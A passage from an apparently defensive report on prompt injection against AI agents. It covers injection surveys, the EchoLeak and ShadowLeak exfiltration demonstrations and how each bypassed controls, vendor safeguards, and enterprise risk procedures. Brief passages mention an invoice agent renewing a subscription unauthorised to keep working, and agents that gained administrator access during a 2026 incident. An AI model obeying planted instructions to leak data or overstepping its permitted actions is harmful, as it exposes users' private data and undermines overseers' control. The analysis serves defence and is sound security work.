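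The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts behind this percentage, which makes it hard to know how much of the growth is noise. A rise from 50 pages to 66 could easily be chance, since the difference of 16 is only 1.5 times its standard error (√116, or about 10.8), whereas a rise from 500 to 660 would be 4.7 times its standard error. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the varying size of the monthly snapshots.

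In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about eight pages in a million, so an agent that read a thousand random pages a day would come across a page with an injection about every four months.

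Real agents visit some sites more than others. Injections were rarer on the most popular sites and more common on some kinds, such as job listing and shopping sites. The site's own operator had planted 81% of the injections, and only 2% came from user comments and similar posts.

Khodayari and colleagues found more injections through two services that scan internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 on 2,042 hosts. The table sorts the injections by apparent purpose, and some are counted under more than one.

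| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Benchmarks and proofs focus on theft and unauthorised actions, which are rare in this table. Most of these injections would only distort the agent's answer, so a runtime monitor would have no forbidden tool call to block. For this reason, Costa and colleagues left a planted hotel recommendation out of FIDES's count of successful attacks. But a company whose agent ranks job applicants should care about the 48 injections that promoted a candidate, even though none of them would violate a typical policy.

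Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 such injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small open models did so in 8.0% of runs on plain text, while the commercial models did so in 5 of 800 runs across all formats. Overall, the models followed injections most often in plain text, probably because it lacks the markup that shows which text is hidden from human readers. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it, so a warning in the answer doesn't prove that the attack failed.

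These models had no tools, so the test measures distorted summaries rather than stolen data. Some of the low rates also reflect runs that ended in errors. When the models received the server's complete raw response, they followed 0.2% of injections, but 25.8% of runs failed, often because the page was too long.

Neither study provides a reliable long-term trend. Among affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in the earlier copy. For copies from three months earlier, the share was 93%. This difference is not reliable evidence of growth because the sample excludes pages whose owners had removed an injection before October 2025.

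### EchoLeak

The best-documented attack on a private mailbox is a demonstration. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's mail and files, leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, on its own servers by May and published it in June in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

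*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account. The victim only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot retrieved the hostile email along with internal material, followed its instructions and put confidential data in the web address of an image in its answer. The victim's software then requested the image automatically. Microsoft had three controls that should have prevented this.

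| Control | Purpose | Why it failed | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Block emails that contain instructions for Copilot | The email read like a request to its human recipient | Model behaviour |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from answers | The filter did not recognise every way of writing a link | Unmediated channel |
| Content security policy | Load images only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request | Policy |

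Reddy and Gujral's account of the attack includes no attack success rate for the classifier and no proof about the other two controls, so it is unclear what evidence Microsoft had relied on. A benchmark with hostile emails that read like ordinary office requests might have exposed the classifier's weakness. But AgentDojo, for example, would have missed this leak because it has no chat window that loads images.

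A proof about Copilot's tool calls would also not have covered the leak, because displaying an answer is not a tool call. Copilot couldn't send email on its own. The content security policy was deterministic and correctly blocked addresses that were not on its list, but the list included a service that could forward requests. OpenAI's network restrictions failed in a similar way in July 2026, when agents used a shared package service to reach the internet.

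Experts disagree about how serious and how new EchoLeak was. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system. Willison (2025), who proposed the dual LLM pattern, instead describes it as an extended variant of leaks already found in a dozen products.

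Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. EchoLeak therefore proves that an attack on a widely used product was possible, but it has no known victims.

### Other products, and the lack of known victims

A demonstration called ShadowLeak targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that can browse the web and, with the user's permission, read Gmail. A hostile email contained hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The researchers reported that this worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The model followed the email's instructions, but the policy governing the agent's actions was also at fault, since nothing outside the model seems to have stopped the agent from opening any web address after it had read private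 mail.

In the Claude Code case from the first section, commands required human approval, but one was mistakenly exempted. The evidence that such a list of exemptions is correct is mainly the judgement of the people who wrote it. Neither testing with a fixed set of injections nor proving that the approval requirement was enforced would necessarily have revealed the mistake.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies eleven attacks on real products by the security principles they violated. All eleven violated secure information flow, six violated least privilege (the principle that software should have only the permissions it needs), and three violated complete mediation. The researchers chose the cases to support an argument for system-level controls, so the counts don't show how common each failure is. The classification also depends on judgement. The paper's discussion of the attack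 on ChatGPT's memory includes least privilege among the violated principles, but its table does not.

The researchers call these attacks "real-world" because the products are real, but they name no victims in the two cases they describe in detail. A sponsored article in SC Media, written by an employee of the security company Sophos after Google's study, likewise describes the best-known examples as research demonstrations. The employee had seen no widely understood enterprise-wide catastrophe.

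In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents caused harm by compromising Hugging Face's systems and gaining administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. This happened during internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards turned off, and no outside attacker directed the agents. The incident is evidence about how well the surrounding software contained them, and it shouldn't be counted as a prompt injection.

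### Which products enforce rules outside the model

Several large companies released deterministic controls in 2026, although most customers have to choose to use them.

| Product | What it enforces | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy | Rules about which tools an agent may call, and with what inputs | Generally available since March |
| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode | No live web browsing, and several tools disabled | Optional, and available to personal accounts from June |
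| Microsoft Agent Framework | FIDES's labels and policies | Experimental and opt-in, announced in May |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Labels on results from some of GitHub's tools | Experimental and off by default |

Amazon Web Services (AWS) checks each tool call at a gateway outside the agent's code, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). This is closer to Progent than to FIDES because the rules concern tools and inputs rather than where the data came from. Customers can write rules in ordinary English, which AWS converts into Cedar, a formal policy language. Someone still has to check that the converted rule matches what the customer meant.

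In June, AWS extended the same policy layer with guardrails that help detect injections (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). "Policy" can therefore mean either a fixed rule or a detector, and a customer who is told that it blocks an attack would need to ask which one is meant.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode removes capabilities instead of tracking data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, it "deterministically disables" certain tools that an attacker could use to extract data. It also limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. That should block the kind of route ShadowLeak used.

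The mode doesn't stop the model from reading or following an injection. Willison (2026) quotes a warning on OpenAI's help page that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of an answer. The guarantee covers outgoing data, and users lose some features in exchange. OpenAI doesn't consider the mode necessary for most people.

Microsoft has begun to move information-flow control from research into practice. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announces that FIDES is now part of Agent Framework, a library for building agents. Developers have to label each data source themselves, and the framework treats the results of any unlabelled tool as trusted and public. One forgotten label can therefore leave an attack outside FIDES's guarantee. Microsoft lists this as a limitation and has asked developers whether the framework should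 treat unlabelled results as untrusted instead.

The announcement's example also shows how easily people can misread a policy. An agent sorts bug reports, and a hostile report tells it to publish the contents of a secret file in a comment. Microsoft first says that FIDES refuses to post comments while any untrusted text is in scope. In the later step-by-step account, FIDES refuses because the agent has also read a private file. If the later account is right, a hostile report could still make the agent post a false comment, as long as the comment contained nothing private.

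Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes work with GitHub, whose tool server can now label content from public repositories as untrusted and public, and content from private repositories as trusted and private. A monitor can then prevent an agent that has read both kinds of content from posting in public, which would stop an attack that researchers demonstrated about a year earlier. However, the labels depend on whether the repository is public, not on who wrote the text. If an employee copies an outsider's bug report into a private repository, the copy is labeled trusted.

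GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, can enforce these labels when the user turns on an experimental setting. It doesn't yet cover all tools or support other companies' servers. The Sophos author claims that no mainstream agent software has adopted designs like CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern. But Agent Framework includes a quarantined model, so the claim seems right only if we exclude experimental features and developer libraries.

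Microsoft says most agents in production still rely on a defensive prompt or a hand-made list of permitted actions, but gives no figures. No company seems to have published security results from production use of the controls in the table. Amazon names customers of AgentCore as a whole, such as Thomson Reuters and Workday, but the list doesn't show which of them use Policy.

The tests on AgentDojo are therefore still the main evidence of how much legitimate work is blocked by information-flow control. They don't measure how often busy employees approve a tool call they should have refused. We might learn that from a company's approval logs.

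### Why few incidents are known

A successful injection can be very hard to notice. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, and the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the records of the victim's browser or their employer's computers. Victims who discover a theft may also have reasons not to make it public.

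An absence of reports is weak evidence that no attacks have succeeded. Let *q* be the probability that someone detects and publicly reports a successful attack. If attacks are independent, the probability of no reports after *n* successes is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 50%, there is about a 97% chance of at least one report after five successes. If *q* is 1%, there could be almost 300 successes before the chance of no reports fell to 5%. Nobody knows *q*, and it may be well below 1% for an attack designed to leave no trace on the victim's side.

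Statements such as Microsoft's about EchoLeak are stronger evidence than silence, because a company that runs the service can search its own records. But they still depend on what those records contain and on whether the company knows what to look for. The web surveys have a similar weakness, because they search for known phrases and miss unusual wording. A hostile site can also show an injection only to AI agents and serve an innocent page to everyone else. A search for known phrases might have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like a request to a colleague.

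Demonstrations have the opposite bias because researchers choose products where they expect to find a flaw, keep working until an attack succeeds, and publish the successes. A 100% success rate in a controlled test doesn't measure what fraction of real attempts would work against users with different settings and habits.

Past attacks may also be a poor guide to future ones. Google suggests that criminals used to find injection difficult and unrewarding, partly because a compromised agent often failed to carry out the malicious action. Agents have since become more capable, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers can use their own agents to automate attacks. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated.

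The agents' permissions are changing too. Many companies still require a person to approve consequential actions, which may be one reason so few thefts are known. A company that removes those approvals because few incidents are known would be relying on a record made while the approvals were in place.

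## How an enterprise can weigh the two kinds of evidence

Few companies can wait for a better record of incidents before they deploy an agent, so most will have to rely on benchmark scores and formal proofs. The damage the agent could do is a better starting point than the quality of whichever evidence the vendor offers, because the possible damage determines which evidence is relevant.

### A procedure that starts with the damage

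OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the term *maximum completed effect* for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision has to be made. Suppose an agent reads customer records and drafts replies, and an employee approves each reply. The approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the records, and the approval doesn't stop it from disclosing them by any other route it is permitted to use.

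A company can build a procedure around this idea:

1. List the worst actions the agent could complete if an attacker chose its tool calls.
2. For each action, find out whether a guarantee excludes it, and under which assumptions.
3. Test those assumptions in the actual deployment.
4. Use benchmarks to measure utility, to catch regressions and to estimate the harms that the guarantee leaves open.
5. If the remaining risk is too high, reduce the agent's access and return to the first step.

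The listed actions should be specific enough for a vendor to prove them impossible and for a tester to look for them, such as "pays an account that is not in the supplier register" rather than "misuses the finance system".

The second step usually shows that a rule excludes only some of the items on the list. For the email assistant, a rule against sending mail outside the organization excludes forwarding the mailbox to a stranger. The rule still allows a false message to a colleague, and it doesn't cover a leak through an image in the chat window.

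To test the assumptions, OpenAI recommends planting harmful instructions in otherwise useful content, following the path to the affected system and confirming that the control limits the outcome. The model may ignore the planted instructions, so the tester should also replace the model with a script that requests the forbidden call.

Fixed benchmarks work well for catching regressions, because the attacks stay the same while the agent changes. If a vendor replaces the model and successful attacks rise from 6 to 30 out of 629, the new model is probably easier to attack. The third step is still needed when the score is unchanged, because the same update may have added a tool that bypasses the monitor.

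At the last step, the enterprise may decide not to deploy the agent. David C writes that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Two ways to expect 0.2 successful attacks

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company's agent receives 20 hostile emails a year. The company can rely on a trained model with a benchmark attack success rate of 1%, or add a control backed by a formal proof. It estimates a 2% chance that one of the proof's assumptions is false this year, in which case half of the attacks would succeed.

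| Basis for the estimate | Calculation | Expected successes per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark ASR of 1% | 20 × 0.01 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Adaptive ASR of 50% | 20 × 0.5 | 10 | Almost 100% |
| Proved control | 0.02 × 20 × 0.5 | 0.2 | 2% |

The benchmark and the proved control have the same average number of expected successes, but the two figures assume different attackers. The benchmark figure assumes that real emails resemble the test cases. The figure for the proved control assumes that attackers succeed half the time once the control has failed. If those attackers were only as strong as those in the benchmark, the expected number of successes with the control would be 0.02 × 20 × 0.01, or 0.004.

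Attackers can exceed the benchmark success rate by adapting, and even a few who do can account for most of the expected successes. Suppose 2 of the 20 emails come from someone who has practised on the same product and each has a 50% chance of success, while the other 18 each have a 1% chance. The expected number of successes is then 18 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.5, or 1.18, and those two emails account for 85% of it. The surveys of real injections don't show what share of a company's attackers will be this determined.

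The company has more influence over the 2%. Rewording an email can't make a monitor skip a call the software always sends to it. An attacker can look for an existing fault, but so can the company, which has access to the settings and logs. The table assumes that a fault lasts all year. If the fault instead appears at a random time and a monthly check catches it, it lasts half a month on average, and the expected number of successes falls from 0.2 to about 0.008.

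The 2% is also harder to estimate than an attack success rate. No benchmark measures a company's own configuration errors, and an engineer who has just checked the system may well underestimate the figure.

Successful attacks are more clustered under the proved control than under the 1% ASR. With the 1% ASR, they tend to come one at a time, about once every five years. With the proved control, a company has no successful attacks in 98 years out of 100 and about ten in each of the other two. If a vendor sells the product to 1,000 such companies and the false assumption concerns software they share, the 1% ASR gives about 200 successful attacks a year, scattered among the customers. The proved control gives a 2% chance each year of about 10,000 successful attacks, and otherwise none.

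Two options can therefore have the same expected loss even though one is much more likely to ruin the company. The company can reduce that risk with a limit that doesn't depend on the same assumption, such as a daily cap on payments that its bank enforces.

### What blocked tasks and approvals add

The control also costs money when nobody attacks. Suppose that each year it blocks 500 legitimate tasks, which then take an employee ten minutes each, and produces 2,000 approval prompts, which take 15 seconds each. At $60 an hour, the blocked tasks cost $5,000 a year and the prompts cost $500.

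In this example, the control prevents 98% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. It pays for itself when the average loss per successful attack exceeds the break-even figure in the last column.

| Attackers | Successes without the control | Successes with it | Break-even loss per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generic | 0.2 | 0.004 | About $28,000 |
| 2 of 20 adaptive | 1.18 | 0.024 | About $4,800 |
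| All adaptive | 10 | 0.2 | About $560 |

The control is worthwhile against any of these attackers if a successful attack steals a $100,000 payment, and against none of them if the attack produces a misleading summary that wastes $50 of someone's time. The company needs to know the attackers' skill only for losses in between.

A blocked task may do more harm than the loss of ten minutes. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed alternatives. For example, an employee might paste a private mailbox into an unapproved chatbot, where the protection no longer applies at all. The drawbacks measured on AgentDojo are a starting point, but the company needs figures for its own tasks.

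Each approval takes an employee little effort, but employees make mistakes. Suppose the company uses approvals instead of the proved control, and adaptive attackers get the agent to request ten harmful actions a year. If employees wrongly approve one in ten, one attack a year succeeds, which is five times the expected number with the proved control. The error rate may be higher than one in ten, since only about one prompt in 200 is hostile.

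*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a vigilant reader can miss data that an attacker has encoded in a draft email with non-printing characters. OpenAI recommends that an approval prompt show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, rather than just the name of a familiar service. That should help an employee notice a wrong recipient, but not invisible text, which ordinary software would have to remove before the employee sees the draft.

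### Designs that leave less to prove

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that apply this rule to some degree.

| Pattern | How it works | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that the list doesn't cover |
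| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted data | The contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | A document can still misrepresent itself |
| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads the data, and the planner handles only variables | The quarantined model's text can be false or contain hidden data |
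| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that handles the data | The contents of the program's outputs |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Injections in the data that remains |

In the map-reduce example, an agent looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file included, but could do the same by sending an actual invoice. The yes-or-no answer can't carry an instruction for the agent to read other files.

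Fixing the plan in advance gives weaker protection when the permitted tools are broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a desktop assistant that commits to using only commands that search for and move files. An injection could still make it search for sensitive files and put them on a public network drive.

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" promises "provable resistance" in its abstract, but its case studies argue from the structure of each design and give no formal proofs. A company that adopts one of the patterns should treat the case for it as an informal argument and ask separately for a formal proof. The patterns are simple enough to make it fairly obvious which actions to test in the procedure above.

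Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mainly recommend building agents for specific applications. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) provides a quicker screening test. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
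- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three without starting a new session, Meta requires supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". A company with an email agent could let it read only mail from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

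Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reject the idea that email within a company is relatively safe. An injected message could ask a colleague to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. Meta's restriction to trusted recipients would stop the mailbox's contents from being sent to a stranger but would let this message through. A company that listed "sends false instructions to staff" in the first step therefore needs more than the Rule of Two.

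Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost, describes a diagram that labels every pair of properties "Safe". Meta's text claims only that the rule avoids the highest-impact consequences of prompt injection, and warns that a compliant design can fail when a user blindly confirms a prompt. A compliant agent with no private data can still post spam in the company's name if it reads hostile pages and can fill in web forms.

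### Where current advice agrees and differs

Most current guidance recommends that companies plan for some prompt injections to succeed. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, updated its list of ten risks for language-model applications in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model can do and what its outputs can reach.

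Practitioners ranked prompt injection first on that list, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to stop injections, so that fewer successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but low attacker interest or poor detection would produce the same record. The ranking is evidence of expert concern, but a company shouldn't infer an attack rate from it.

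Specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, took a similar position in guidance published in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* quotes their rule that "The model is never the control". The specialists recommend denying every tool call unless a policy engine allows it, and limiting the data an agent retrieves to what its user is authorised to see.

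The limit on retrieval does little for the email assistant, because its user is allowed to see her whole mailbox and an injection can use the same access. Denying calls by default is more useful here, if the policy is sound.

The sources disagree about how much a company should let agents do. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice excludes both the email assistant and an agent that pays invoices. The SANS and AWS specialists allow high-impact actions if a person checks each one, and let low-impact actions run unattended when the system's confidence is high.

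David C, who works at the NCSC, endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the company can't read its files, so an agent that has read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. This is stricter than the Rule of Two, which would allow the agent to read both the email and the files as long as it couldn't send anything out. The stricter rule also protects against hostile text that distorts an answer about private data, but it prevents an assistant from combining the email with the files.

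The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not settled these disagreements. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that commenters widely agreed existing security principles still apply but need adapting for agents. The publication summarises opinions and does not set a pass mark for products. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and many others asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than create a separate one.

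Several of these sources recommend starting with limited access and expanding it gradually. OpenAI suggests that a company add capabilities as it gains evidence that the limits work. A pilot without incidents is poor evidence that they do. If none of 20 hostile emails succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is still 14%, and that assumes future attackers are no better. Direct tests of the limits are more informative, and the company can run them before any hostile email arrives.

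### A reader with no consequential tools

Suppose an online shop uses a model to summarise product reviews. The model can't buy anything, send messages or read customer records, and its only output is text for shoppers. The worst outcome on the list is a misleading recommendation, which a hostile review can cause without any tool call.

A benchmark is sufficient here if it measures how often a planted review changes the recommendation. AgentDojo's score for stolen data or unauthorised payments would be irrelevant. If the shop receives 20 hostile reviews a year and each successful one costs it $50, even an attack success rate of 100% would cost only $1,000 a year, so the shop doesn't need an upper bound on that rate, which no benchmark can supply.

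The shop should still check that its page doesn't load images or follow links from the model's answer, and that no other agent acts on the summary. It can also easily use the map-reduce pattern, in which a separate model turns each review into ratings for a few fixed categories and ordinary software combines them. A hostile review can then raise or lower its own product's rating but can't change how the model rates another product's reviews.

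Some agents without tools can do more harm than this. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. If the company rejects people based on the system's scores, an error can keep someone from getting a job, and the company may not find out. It should have a person read the CVs near the cut-off, or keep the model's score out of the decision.

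### A fixed invoice workflow

An agent that pays invoices can lose far more money in one step. The company should require a guarantee here, and the task is regular enough to make one possible. The payment system, outside the model, could enforce three rules:

- The account must match the supplier's entry in the company's register.
- Total payments against a purchase order must not exceed the approved amount.
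- The agent must not be able to change the register or the purchase orders.

The second rule matters because a list of permitted payees alone would allow duplicate payments. Together, the rules prevent the agent from paying a new account or overpaying an order, whatever instructions the invoice contains. They also block some unauthorised purchases that involve no attacker. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody has authorised the agent to make a new contract. The rules would block this renewal because it has no approved purchase order.

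To test the assumptions, an engineer can use the agent's credentials to try to pay an unregistered account, edit the register and pay the same order twice. The company should repeat these tests when anything connected to the agent changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent whose owner reviews its broad permissions only at launch. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed the actions.

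The guarantee leaves some fraud possible. A genuine supplier can bill for goods it never delivered, up to the approved amount. An attacker who controls a supplier's mailbox can ask for a change of bank details, and an employee may make the change by hand. These risks existed before the agent, and the company still needs its usual checks on deliveries and bank details.

Benchmarks are useful for everything else. The company should measure how many legitimate invoices the agent processes and how often it misreads an amount. Near-target injections are the most relevant attacks, because an altered amount below the approved limit breaks none of the three rules.

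If the rules already decide which payments go out, the company may not need an agent. A model without tools can read the invoice and fill in a form, and conventional software can do the rest. The six agencies advise organisations to consider such lower-risk alternatives for repetitive work.

### An open-ended assistant with private data

The third deployment is an assistant that reads all of a user's mail and files, sends messages to anyone, and acts on instructions such as "deal with my inbox". It has all three properties in Meta's rule. An ASR near zero doesn't justify this deployment, because the worst case is the loss of the whole mailbox, and one determined attacker may be enough to cause it.

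A proof doesn't justify it either, because a strict policy blocks most of what the user wants, while a loose one permits the harmful action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the request "Reply to this email with the information the sender is requesting" as an example for an email assistant. The sender is an outsider whose untrusted email determines what information the user will release from private mail. No general rule can distinguish a customer who asks for a delivery date from a fraudster who asks for a contract.

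The company therefore has to reduce the assistant's access before either kind of evidence can justify deployment. It has several options:

- Let the assistant draft replies but not send them, and remove invisible characters from the drafts.
- Give it only the folders that relate to the customer who wrote.
- Use separate sessions for outside mail and for confidential files.
- Let it research on the web first, then permanently disable outside communication before it opens private data in the same session.

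Meta gives the last option as an example of a safe change within a session. Like the fence, it works only if no route for outgoing data remains.

Each option changes the worst actions on the list, so the company should repeat the procedure. An assistant that drafts replies from one customer's folder can at worst disclose that folder to someone impersonating the customer, and only if the user approves the draft. A company might accept that risk after measuring how often its staff catch planted errors in drafts.

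Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that fixing an email assistant's plan in advance would not reduce its utility for most uses, because untrusted data should rarely determine which actions it takes. That may be true for requests like "send today's schedule to my boss", but it seems optimistic for people who want the assistant to deal with their inbox, given how many AgentDojo tasks the tested designs failed to complete.

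### The case for layers that sometimes fail

Training, filters and marked text can't provide the guarantee that the invoice workflow needs. They are still worth having in all three deployments, and they protect against some harms that a monitor can't.

They also reduce the damage when a proof's assumption is false. In the example with 20 hostile emails, half of the attacks succeeded once the control had failed. If better training cut that share to 10%, the expected number of successful attacks would fall from 0.2 to 0.04. The proved control and the trained model protect against different failures, so a company gains by using both.

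Attacks also become more expensive. *SecPO*'s training raised the average cost of a successful attack from about $6 to $35. This won't deter someone seeking a single $100,000 payment, but it could make a scheme that earns $20 per victim unprofitable if each victim requires a new attack. Filters can also alert the security team while an attacker is still experimenting, even if a later attempt would have succeeded.

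A company can multiply the failure rates of several layers to get a combined rate only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a filter misses 20% of hostile emails and the model would obey 10% of all hostile emails. If the failures are independent, 2% of the emails succeed. But if the filter misses every email the model would obey, 10% succeed. An attacker who adapts to both layers searches for emails that get past both, so a company can learn how much the second layer adds only by testing the layers together against adaptive attacks.

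David C recommends measures that make injection harder and advises buyers to beware of any vendor that claims to "stop" it. OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews an action. It recommends never relying on an advisory check alone to prevent an effect that must not happen automatically. For reversible effects, such as a misfiled email, an advisory check may be enough.

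### Questions for a vendor

A vendor who offers a score should be able to answer these questions:

- Which benchmark version, attack text, model and averaging method produced the score, and can we rerun the test?
- How many different attacker goals and wordings did it include?
- What was the ASR for the same agent without your defence?
- Who designed attacks against this particular defence, how many attempts did they make, and did the same method break other agents?
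- Did the attackers try to cause any of the worst actions on our list?
- What were the benign utility and the number of approvals with the same settings?
- Did you test the finished product or only the model, and will you repeat the test after each update?

For a proof, a buyer should ask:

- Which event does the proof rule out, and what can the attacker control and see?
- Has a program checked the proof, and who has compared its definitions with the real product?
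- Which assumptions concern your software, which concern our configuration, and which concern the model's behaviour?
- How does the system treat a new tool or a data source that nobody has labelled?
- Which actions on our list does the policy still allow?
- What share of our own tasks can the agent complete under that policy, and how many of them need approval?
- If an assumption fails on a Friday night, who finds out, and how quickly can they stop the agent and revoke its access?
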